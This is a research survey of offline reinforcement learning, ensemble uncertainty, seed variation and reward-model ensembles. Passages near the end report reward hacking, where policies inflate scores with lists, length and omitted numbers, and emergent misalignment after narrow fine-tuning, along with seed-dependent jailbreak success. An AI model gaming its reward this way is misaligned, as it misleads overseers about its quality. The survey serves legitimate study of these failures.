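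Unlike CQL, PARS mostly leaves the estimates of unrecorded actions inside the hull alone. This avoids lowering the estimates of recorded actions nearby, but it relies on the network to interpolate sensibly between recorded actions, which is riskier in some tasks than in others. A dose between two recorded doses of a drug is often reasonable, but if the recorded actions steer left or right around a tree, an action halfway between them would hit it.

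The study compared average scores on 28 D4RL data sets, on a scale where 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert:

| Tasks | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 20.5 | 40.8 | 50.7 | 81.6 |
| Robot hand | 64.7 | 54.0 | 69.3 | 79.9 |
| Walking, running and hopping | 58.2 | 60.8 | 59.9 | 77.3 |

The penalty accounts for only part of the lead. PARS builds on TD3+BC, which also keeps the policy near recorded actions. It can use several value networks at once, and the researchers tried around ten combinations of settings. When they added PARS's two parts to IQL, reward scaling with layer normalisation raised the score in one very large maze from 13.3 to 36.6, while the penalty on impossible actions added almost nothing. That fits the explanation, since IQL's training never uses the estimates that the penalty lowers.

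### Whether value estimates are the main bottleneck

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) disputes the assumption, shared by all these methods, that poor value estimates are the main obstacle to offline learning. The study varied the amount of data and the choice of algorithm, and found that performance is often limited by the rule that turns value estimates into a policy, or by how well the policy handles states it meets only after training. IQL's weighted imitation, for example, fails to use much of what the value network has learned, because it only reweights recorded actions. The study favours rules that follow the slope of the value estimates towards better actions, as DDPG does. It also recommends training the policy further during use and, where possible, collecting data with wider coverage.

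The PARS paper accepts part of this argument. If the recorded actions form two separate clusters and the best action lies between them, weighted imitation will not find it, even with perfect value estimates. A policy that follows the slope of the estimates can reach it. But such a policy can also follow an incorrect slope away from the recorded actions, so a better rule for choosing actions makes the estimates at unrecorded actions more important. The scores support this point. PARS kept TD3+BC's rule for turning estimates into a policy, changed mainly how the value network was trained, and raised the average maze score from 20.5 to 81.6. IQL also improved with scaled rewards but still scored below PARS. The two studies are compatible if either the value estimates or the rule for choosing actions can limit performance, depending on how well the other works.

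When an agent trained offline starts to act and learn from new trials, its performance often drops at once, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) report in *SMAC*. The new trials should in principle correct the agent's overestimates, but the errors change the policy before the new data can correct them. The researchers recorded data from a policy that succeeded 70% of the time and enlarged the data set until it was sufficient for learning an optimal policy, but online training still quickly undid what the agent had learned.

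De Lara and Shkurti suggest that networks that perform badly lie between the offline solution and the best online solution, and that training has to pass through them. When they moved the weights in a straight line from one solution to the other, performance dipped in between on the tasks where agents had got worse after switching to online learning. Their method, SMAC, trains the slope of the value estimates to point towards actions that are common in successful recorded episodes. Agents trained this way switched to online learning without a drop in performance in all six tasks tested. In four of the six, the total shortfall in reward during online training was 34% to 58% smaller than with the best alternative.

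## Whether disagreement between networks shows where estimates are unreliable

An offline agent cannot test its value estimates, so it would help to know which of them lack support in its training data. One approach is to train several networks on the same data from different initialisations and compare their outputs. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2020) describes the intuition that predictions converge where there are data and stay diverse elsewhere. A wide spread would then indicate that an input is unfamiliar.

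When networks give widely different estimates for the same input, at least one of them must be wrong. If two networks predict 4 and 10, at least one is off by 3 or more. But networks can agree and still be wrong, since they could all make the same error.

### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, tested the idea on a cubic curve. They generated 20 points from y = x³, added noise with a standard deviation of 3, and trained five networks. In the simplest version, each network minimised the squared loss, and the spread of the five predictions served as the measure of uncertainty. This worked less well than a version in which each network predicts both a mean μ and a variance σ², using the loss

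½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

A network can reduce the second term by predicting a larger variance, but this increases the first term. The ensemble then combines two kinds of uncertainty:

total variance = average of the predicted σ² + variance of the predicted μ

For example, if five networks predict means of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, each with a variance of 9, the total variance is 9 + 2 = 11. The 9 represents noise in the observations, and the 2 represents disagreement between the networks. Using five networks instead of one helped most far from the training points.

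All five networks trained on the full data set and differed only in their initial weights and in the order of the examples. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, a common way to make models differ, made the results worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. They averaged the networks' class probabilities and measured the entropy of the average, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. On letters, the entropy rose as they added networks. If all the networks had given the same probabilities, adding more would not have changed the entropy, so the rise came from disagreement. For example, if one network assigns 100% probability to a 3 and another assigns 100% to an 8, the average is 50% for each.

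### Keeping the networks apart

Networks in an ensemble can become alike during training. Weight decay, for instance, slowly pulls the two-parameter model ax + bx² to the same solution from every starting point. Pearce and colleagues avoid this by pulling each network towards its own random set of weights instead of towards zero. In the two-parameter model, with a penalty of 0.01 and the training example x = 1, y = 1, a run pulled towards (a, b) = (1, −1) ends at about (1.4975, −0.5025). It predicts 0.985 at x = 2, close to the 1 it would predict without the penalty, so the runs still differ.

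Pearce and colleagues compared the resulting spread with that of Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability distribution over possible models (the prior) and updates it with the data to get a posterior. In a simplified setting, their method generally gives a smaller spread than the posterior. The two match exactly for parameters that don't affect the fit to the data but can affect new predictions, such as the weights of a hidden unit that is inactive at every training input.

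Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modify the outputs of the networks in an ensemble instead of their weights. Each member combines a trainable network f with a fixed random network p and predicts f(x) + p(x). Training adjusts f until the sum fits the data. Suppose the target at a training input is 1, and p outputs 3 in one member and −2 in another. Their f networks learn to output −2 and 3, so both members predict 1. If p outputs 4 and −1 at an unfamiliar input, and both f networks output 0.5, the members predict 4.5 and −0.5.

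This matters for exploration because an agent that has never received a reward has only zeros to learn from. Osband and colleagues point out that an ordinary ensemble may then learn to predict zero everywhere, which gives the agent no reason to visit new states. With random priors, some member will probably overrate an unvisited state. The agent picks one member at random for each episode and follows that member's estimates, so when it picks one that overrates the state, it can pursue that state over many steps.

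One test of random priors used a grid with N rows and N columns. The agent starts in the top left corner, falls one row per step and moves left or right. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, and the agent receives a reward of 1 only if it moves right at every step. Random exploration needs at least on the order of 2ᴺ episodes to learn to do this. For an ensemble of 20 networks with random priors, the learning time grew roughly as N³. Ordinary ensembles did not scale to large grids, and pulling each network's weights towards their initial values gave little or no benefit. On a task that required swinging up a pole and balancing it, only the agent with random priors ever earned a positive reward.

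### Random network distillation and Bayesian inference

Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives a similar warning without an ensemble. It trains a predictor network to copy the outputs of a fixed, random target network at the training inputs. At a new input, the squared difference between the two networks' outputs measures how unfamiliar the input is. This measure doesn't use the recorded outcomes, so for a set of medical records it would be the same whether the treatments had cured the patients or harmed them.

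Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, in the infinite-width limit, half of the expected squared difference between predictor and target equals the variance between networks in an ensemble trained on the real targets. The factor of one half appears because the difference contains two independent random functions, the frozen target and the predictor's initial function. If the networks have K outputs, the average signal has the same distribution as the variance measured in an ensemble of K + 1 networks.

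An ordinary ensemble does not quite match a Bayesian posterior, because the kernel that describes the initial functions differs from the neural tangent kernel that governs training. The same paper removes this mismatch by changing the frozen target so that the difference between predictor and target is a random draw from the posterior, shifted to have mean zero.

These results require networks of identical design with independent random weights. They also rely on the usual assumptions of wide-network theory, which leave out feature learning. In a small numerical check with 10 training points and 5,000 test points, the gap between the signal and the ensemble variance shrank sharply as the networks became wider.

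The link to Bayesian inference also implies that disagreement between runs is a reliable measure of error only if the prior is realistic. The posterior variance equals the expected squared error of the average prediction if the true function is a random draw from the prior. In the two-parameter model, the average prediction at x = 2 is 3, and the standard deviation between runs is 1.41. If the true a and b came from the same bell curve as the initial ones, 1.41 would also be the typical error. But if the true function were x³, which fits the training example equally well, the average prediction would be off by 5 at x = 2 and by 945 at x = 10, which is about 15 times the standard deviation there.

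The variance formula for wide networks does not contain the recorded outputs, so they cannot correct an unrealistic prior here. Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025) use this property in *Contextual Similarity Distillation* to train a single network to estimate an ensemble's variance from the kernel values between inputs, without the recorded outputs.

### Why the measure must follow future states

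A value estimate can be unreliable even when the present state and action are familiar, because it also depends on what happens later. In the three-state chain discussed earlier, the record includes action a in state 1, but the value of that action depends on the untried action b in state 3. Random network distillation trained on the recorded pairs would not mark action a in state 1 as novel, even though the recorded data don't determine its value.

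Zanger and colleagues, who introduced the chain example, designed a measure called universal value-function uncertainties (UVU) for this problem. It also uses a frozen random network g and a learner u, but u does not copy g directly. It learns by temporal-difference learning from the artificial reward

g(s, a) − γ · g(s′, a′)

With these rewards, g satisfies the Bellman equation. If the record covers everything the policy will do, u therefore recovers g, but if data are missing along the way, it may not. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that u starts at −1 for the untried action:

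| Entry | Frozen g | Artificial reward | Learned u | u − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, b) | 1 | none | −1 | −2 |
| (2, a) | −0.4 | −0.4 − 0.9 × 1 = −1.3 | −1.3 + 0.9 × (−1) = −2.2 | −1.8 |
| (1, a) | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.9 × (−0.4) = 0.86 | 0.86 + 0.9 × (−2.2) = −1.12 | −1.62 |

The error at the untried action carries back to earlier states, shrinking by the discount factor at each step. In the infinite-width limit, the variance of an ensemble of value networks equals half the expected squared error.

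The researchers tested this in a small grid world with four coloured doors. The agent's task was to open the door of a given colour, which earned a reward and moved the agent to a random new place. The offline data came from a policy that was expert at most tasks but systematically failed at some, such as opening any door in the north wall. To improve on this policy, an agent had to rely on actions with no recorded outcomes. At the start of each test, the agent could reject a fixed number of door colours before receiving one of the remaining tasks. A good measure of uncertainty should lead it to reject the tasks affected by this gap in the data.

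On grids of size 10, the largest tested, the average returns were:

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| One network, rejecting tasks at random | 3.39 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 6.53 |
| Random network distillation | 2.25 |
| Random network distillation with an added prior | 5.64 |
| UVU, a single model | 6.72 |

All the ensembles used randomised priors. The difference between UVU and the largest ensemble is within the margin of error, but UVU needs much less computation. Larger ensembles probably did better partly because a variance estimated from a few networks is unreliable. In the wide-network theory, the standard deviation of this estimate is as large as the true variance with 3 networks, but only 24% of it with 35.

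Random network distillation did worse than random rejection. The data contained most combinations of task and grid, including those where the recording policy failed, so the novelty of the starting situation was a poor guide to which later outcomes were missing. Random network distillation scored much better with an added prior, so the details of the method matter too.

### Pessimism from an ensemble

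Offline agents can also use disagreement to avoid risky actions. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) trains N value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates, both in the training targets and when improving the policy. If the estimates for an action follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest one averages about m − 0.56σ for two networks, m − 1.54σ for ten and m − 3.0σ for 500.

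Suppose the estimates for a familiar action average 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and those for an untried action average 6 with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of ten estimates averages about 4.8 for the familiar action and 2.9 for the untried one, so the agent chooses the familiar action. If all ten networks had estimated 6 for the untried action, the agent would have chosen it. CQL, by contrast, penalises actions that are rare in the record whether or not the networks agree about them.

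An and colleagues confirmed that value estimates varied more between networks for random actions than for recorded ones. On 18 data sets from simulated robots, where 100 is an expert's score, the method averaged 84.5, compared with 73.7 for CQL and 16.2 for the underlying method with only two networks. But one of the hopping tasks required 500 networks because the networks had learned similar slopes. Near a recorded action, each network's estimate is roughly the shared value at that action plus its own slope times the distance from it. If all the slopes are the same, the estimates stay together farther from the data, and the lowest is hardly below the average.

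The team therefore added a penalty that pushes the slopes apart. The average score was similar, at 85.2, and the hopping tasks needed fewer than 50 networks, down from 200 to 500 with the original method. The penalty helped most on a dataset of only 5,000 transitions, recorded from people turning a pen with a robotic hand, where it raised the score from 9.5 to 52.1. It made the networks disagree more without adding any information about untried actions, which suggests that their earlier agreement had not come from the data.

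Using the lowest estimate can also hide disagreement about the future. In the chain, two tables that start at +1 and −1 for the untried action normally end at 0.81 and −0.81 for action a in state 1. If both train on the lower of the two next values, both end at −0.81. Both estimates in state 1 are then cautious, but they are identical, so someone who looked only at the spread there would not see that the tables disagree about the untried action.

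### When networks share an error

Disagreement measures only how much predictions vary between training runs, not the error of the average prediction, so it misses errors that all the networks share. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested digit classifiers on letters, the networks agreed most about the letter I because it looks like a 1, even though no digit was the right answer.

A more serious example comes from KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, which has a value network that estimates the probability of winning from a given position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) found that this network badly misjudges certain large groups of stones that form a ring. In games that KataGo lost because of this flaw, its estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before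 the opponent captured the group. KataGo also looks ahead before it moves, but even when it searched 10 million positions per move, it lost 72% of 50 test games.

Other programs have the same flaw. Wang and colleagues report that human players used it to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) adds Golaxy. These results show that separately trained programs can fail on the same kind of position, so an ensemble of them could be confident and wrong. They do not show how closely the programs' value estimates agree on any one position.

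Retraining fixed particular versions of the problem but not the general weakness. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games, and later a few tenths of a per cent, from positions of this kind. The opponent that had exposed the flaw then won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. After further training, the opponent won 47% of its games against that version, again by exploiting ring-shaped groups. A KataGo version from May 2024 still lost 56% of its games to a newer opponent, even when searching 65,536 positions per move.

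Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training the program and training its opponent for nine rounds. After each round, the program reliably beat the opponent it had just trained against. But the final version, searching 512 positions per move, lost 81% of its games to a newly trained opponent. The new positions looked only slightly different to people, but what the network had learned about one variation did not carry over smoothly to the next.

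Changing the architecture did not remove the flaw either. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on larger groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of its games to an opponent adapted to it. The researchers now suspect that the flaw comes from self-play, in which a program trains on games against itself. If so, combining different architectures would not be enough to make an ensemble's errors independent, because all its members could still learn from games that lack the same kinds of positions. Ensembles of reward models may have a similar problem if their members share the same pretraining.

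### Whether networks can agree because an input is unfamiliar

If the predictions of every network in an ensemble drift towards the same constant on unfamiliar high-dimensional inputs, their disagreement could shrink where a warning is most needed. Suppose each network predicts 6, the average training output, plus a term that depends on its seed. If this term's typical size falls from 2 on moderately unfamiliar inputs to 0.1 on very unfamiliar ones, the spread of predictions falls too. For a very unfamiliar input whose true value is 20, the networks would nearly agree, but all would be wrong by about 14.

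The evidence that this happens in practice is indirect. Osband and colleagues describe a similar case when they warn that an ordinary ensemble may predict zero everywhere if all rewards are zero, since zero is then the average of the training targets. But the digit classifiers disagreed more about letters than about digits, so any drift was too weak to make them agree. The theory of wide networks also predicts that networks keep much of their initial function far from the data, which would keep their outputs different. The outcome probably depends on how strongly training has tuned the networks to familiar inputs.

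Drift does less harm if each network also predicts a variance. If five networks all predict a mean of 6 and a variance of 9, their means agree, but the total variance is still 9. In the drift experiments described earlier, the predicted variance grew on unfamiliar inputs. Classifiers have a similar safeguard when all classes are equally common, because they drift towards equal probabilities, which have high entropy even if every network agrees.

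Randomised priors should also help, because the frozen networks they add are not trained, so there is no reason for their outputs to shrink on unfamiliar inputs. However, the designer chooses how large the priors are. Doubling them would roughly double the disagreement far from the data without changing the true values there or the number of training examples.

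## Differences between training runs in large models and reward models

The two-parameter model ax + bx² could differ a lot between runs because it had only one training example. A large language model has billions of parameters, but it also trains on trillions of words, which could make its runs differ far less. Researchers have measured how much they still differ by repeating the training with different random seeds.

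After pretraining a language model to predict text, developers usually fine-tune it by adjusting its weights on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained network instead of random weights, so the pretrained network serves as the initial function in the kernel formula. Two fine-tuning runs share that function only if they start from the same pretrained network.

### One hundred fine-tuning runs of BERT

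In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, Google's 2018 language model, 100 times on the same task. The task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All the runs used the same pretrained weights and the same dataset of examples, MNLI. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into an answer.

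The researchers then tested the runs on sentence pairs built to distinguish between two rules, one based on grammar and the other a shortcut. Under the shortcut, a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. This often works on MNLI because when one sentence implies another, the two tend to share words. But it fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words although neither implies the other.

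| Test | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the MNLI source | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra noun after a preposition ("the judge near the pilot") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive sentence turned into an active one | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Guessing would score 50% on the last three tests. On the standard test, two runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs on average, so no one could have told from that test that one run would get most of the swapped sentences right and another none. On the passive sentences, however, the runs agreed with one another and were nearly always wrong.

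McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. As remedies, they propose a stronger inductive bias or training data that cover more kinds of sentences.

### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that the problem extends well beyond grammar. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models can behave differently on other data.

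An underspecified training procedure produces models that fail in different ways, whereas models trained on data that favour the wrong rule should fail in the same way. For example, one classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped to predict cancer in the training images, so training favours using them in every run, and all the resulting models should fail together on unmarked skin.

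Researchers trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. On the standard ImageNet test, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Copies of a larger model, pretrained on 300 million images, varied less on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but their accuracy on low-contrast images still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Accuracy on the standard test was a poor guide to which copy would be most accurate on damaged images.

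Models with similar average scores can also disagree about individual cases. The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Yet two copies gave different labels to 51% of these photographs on average, compared with 25% of ImageNet photographs from the same classes. Some of that increase is unsurprising, because the copies labeled only 26% of the ObjectNet photographs correctly, and two copies that are both wrong can choose different labels.

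D'Amour and colleagues extended the BERT experiment by also varying the pretraining seed. They pretrained five copies on the same text and fine-tuned each 20 times. Accuracy on MNLI again stayed within about one point, while scores on specially built tests varied widely. The pretraining seed left systematic differences that fine-tuning did not remove.

In another task, the models rated how similar two sentences are. For many professions, the researchers checked whether a model rated a sentence such as "a nurse is walking" as more similar to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across runs. This correlation was only weakly related to how well a run performed the task, so learning the task did not require learning the stereotype.

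### How a tiny change separates two runs

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when training runs diverge. They trained an image classifier up to a chosen step, copied it, and slightly changed the copy's weights. They then trained both networks on the same data in the same order, so any later difference came only from that change.

They compared the trained networks mainly by their loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises as the weights move in a straight line from one network to the other. For example, suppose the model f(x) = abx, with weights (a, b), has to fit x = 1, y = 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly, but halfway between them the weights are (0, 0), so the prediction is 0 and the squared loss is 1, which makes the barrier 1.

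At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to create a large barrier. Small changes made after only 0.5% of training produced much lower barriers. By the halfway point, a change had to be about 10% as large as the initial weights to produce a barrier. Wider, shallower networks and a slower start to training made the runs more stable, but did not remove the initial sensitivity.

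A barrier alone does not prove that two networks give different answers, since both pairs of weights in the small example compute f(x) = x. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered the hidden units of one network to match the other's, but the barriers remained. The networks' internal signals also differed. This suggests that the networks had learned different functions, although the study did not test them on inputs outside the training distribution.

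The evidence for BERT is more direct. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the 100 fine-tuning runs. Grouping the runs by whether a barrier separates them gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by success on the word-overlap test. In this case, the barrier separates runs that use grammar from runs that use the shortcut.

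Pretrained networks were far more stable during fine-tuning than randomly initialised ones, but longer pretraining did not always help. On two of five language tasks, BERT was more sensitive after two million steps of pretraining than after 20,000 or 200,000. OLMo, a more recent language model, also became less stable in some cases after longer pretraining.

### Seed effects in recent language models

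The random seed hardly affects how well a language model predicts ordinary text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the loss of a model with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of 0.008 between runs. A difference of that size changes the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) by less than 1%.

Scores on particular skills can vary more. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion parameters differed greatly on several benchmarks across eight seeds, and substantial differences remained when only the initial weights changed. Their scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, were relatively stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training first on artificial data improves models with 3 billion parameters. The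 effect had the same direction in all three seeds for every category of practical task, but on a grammar test it ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so an experiment with one seed could have found either a loss or a gain.

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 new models, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes this training as broadly stable, but a few runs were clear outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that different runs assign to each token. The runs became similar early in training and then drifted apart. Runs of the larger models later became more similar again, but those of the smallest never did. Runs also agreed less on words that are rare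 in the training data.

Reinforcement learning can be fairly repeatable too. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code with three seeds per setting. Across seeds, the share of problems solved on the first attempt had a standard deviation below 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter models and about 0.7 to 1 point for 7-billion-parameter models.

A speech recogniser showed a much larger gap between familiar and unfamiliar data in how much its training runs differed. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech model built on a language model with 2 billion parameters, using 460 hours of audiobook recordings and six seeds. Every run started from identical weights, so the seeds affected only the order of the data and which units dropout switched off. On new audiobook recordings, the runs' word error rates differed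 by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from many different speakers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest error on Common Voice. For a version with 8 billion parameters and three seeds, the largest differences were 0.06 and 2.66 points. With 960 hours of more varied training speech, the seed had less influence on the differences in error between groups of speakers, but it still had some.

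Pretraining may affect which cases a model gets wrong more than it affects the model's overall error rate. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied small models trained to refuse harmful requests. They found that the pretraining run had more influence than the choice of training data on which requests got through, but the data had more influence on how many did.

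Some apparent differences between runs are only measurement noise. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) sorted problems by difficulty using 32 sampled answers to each. The resulting sets overlapped by 0.751 between separately trained models, where 1 means identical sets. But two tests of the same model overlapped by only 0.798, so resampling alone reproduced about 81% of the apparent disagreement. Small test sets can also mislead. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across 1,000 fine-tuning runs of a smaller BERT, but estimated that the standard deviation would be only 0.21 on unlimited data from the same source. For a larger BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation was real.

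### Reward models as value estimates for text

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's responses. In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the score estimates how much a person would value it. The episode ends with the response, so the training target, unlike those in Q-learning, contains no estimate of a later state's value.

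People usually find it easier to compare two responses than to give each a number. Developers therefore collect pairs in which someone preferred one response to the other, and commonly fit the scores r with the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

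The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt would not change how well the model fits the comparisons. This makes it hard to combine several reward models, because each may have a different zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, removed the ambiguity by adding a small penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

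The scores can then improve a language model, here called the policy, in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself to maximise

average score − λ · (distance from the original policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved. A small λ lets the policy change a lot. Either method favours responses that may be unlike those in the preference data, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

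### Reward models that agree until a policy optimises them

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay true to the source.

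The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones agreed with the human choice 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

The differences appeared when one reward model picked the best of n responses and the others scored its choice. As with Q-values, the highest score tends to be an overestimate, so the others scored the choice lower. Reward models from the same pretrained copy as the one that picked the response still scored it fairly high, but those from other copies scored it significantly lower. Larger models showed the same gap. On the Reddit and assistant tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

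Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained network therefore share some of its errors, as the analogy with the initial function suggests. But changing the pretraining seed changed the sample of text as well as the initial weights, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the initial weights.

The reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries diverged further during reinforcement learning, especially with a small λ and between reward models from different pretraining runs. The policy had become closely fitted to the reward model used to train it.

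Fine-tuning seeds can still matter. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), researchers trained ten reward models that shared a frozen language model, updating only the final part that outputs the score. The variance of the ten scores for the same response averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets, or a standard deviation of about 2. Different zero points did not explain this disagreement. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a change of 2 in the gap between two responses' scores can move the predicted preference from 50% to 88%.

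*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows another limit of judging reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons. A more accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly if it gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores. For example, a reward model might rank every response correctly but place all the scores between 0.50 and 0.51, so that training changes the policy very slowly. A less accurate one with scores spread from 0 to 1 could produce more improvement in the same training time. Since the spread depends on the responses the policy generates, the best reward model for one language model may not be the best for another.

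### Ensembles and the errors they share

Averaging several reward models helps when their errors differ. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five from the same run. On Reddit summaries, they let the policy write up to 64 candidates and used a larger reward model as the judge. The judge preferred the selected summary to one from the original policy in the following share of cases:

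| Reward model used for selection | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

The larger judge was trained on the same preference data, so it could share the smaller models' errors. The researchers also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen these data, as a judge. It too favoured the ensembles, but it revealed more cases of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors while its responses get worse.

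No ensemble of reward models prevented every such case. After training with an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Models trained to write factually accurate summaries wrote shorter ones and left out numbers, which gave them fewer claims to get wrong.

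Small trends in the preference data, such as a preference for slightly longer summaries, can produce these shared errors. Suppose five reward models learn to add between 0.9 and 1.1 points for every extra 100 characters. For a summary 1,000 characters longer than usual, they add between 9 and 11 points. The standard deviation of these bonuses is about 0.7, so subtracting it from the average still leaves a bonus of more than 9, whatever readers would think of the extra text. Eisenstein and colleagues tried this kind of subtraction and found that how they combined the scores usually made little difference.

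Pretraining five separate models is expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists cheaper alternatives, such as giving one network several outputs, training small add-on modules, or averaging the weights of several reward models. Methods that start from one pretrained network don't vary the pretraining, so they keep that source of shared errors.

### Value networks during language-model training

Some methods for training language models use a second learned estimate. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Eisenstein and colleagues used, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. A value network estimates the final score of a response while it is still unfinished. If the estimate is 0.6, training makes the chosen tokens more likely when the response ends up scoring 1 and less likely when it scores 0.

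In the simplest form of this method, errors in the value network do less harm than errors in a Q-function. Suppose that two tokens are equally likely and lead to scores of 1 and 0. With a correct estimate of 0.5, the scores minus the estimate are +0.5 and −0.5. With an incorrect estimate of 3.5, they are −2.5 and −3.5. Training then pushes down whichever token it samples, but it pushes the worse one down harder. Individual updates become noisier, but the average change to the policy stays the same. Bootstrapping weakens this protection because it replaces part of the actual outcome with the value network's later estimates.

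The policy also keeps producing new text, and training the value network on the actual scores for that text can correct its errors there. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) avoids the value network by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing each score with the group's average. But the scores may still come from a reward model, and generating more responses does not provide information about what people would think of them. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the answer.

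### Whether data leave only a few plausible continuations

Some researchers expect the training data to determine most of how a large model generalises. They think gradient descent is likely to find only a few ways to extend the data to unseen inputs, and that the initial weights have little influence. Experiments with narrow fine-tuning give this view some support. Fine-tuning a language model on insecure code or bad medical advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, a change that at first seems unpredictable.

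Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predicted much of this behaviour before fine-tuning. They compared the model's internal signals for a new question with its average signals for the fine-tuning questions. The closer the two were, the more harmful the later answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. They chose the layer with the strongest correlation, which inflates this figure, but many other layers showed the same pattern. When they kept the content of the examples but changed the format from advice to code, or the reverse, the rate of harmful answers fell by about half.

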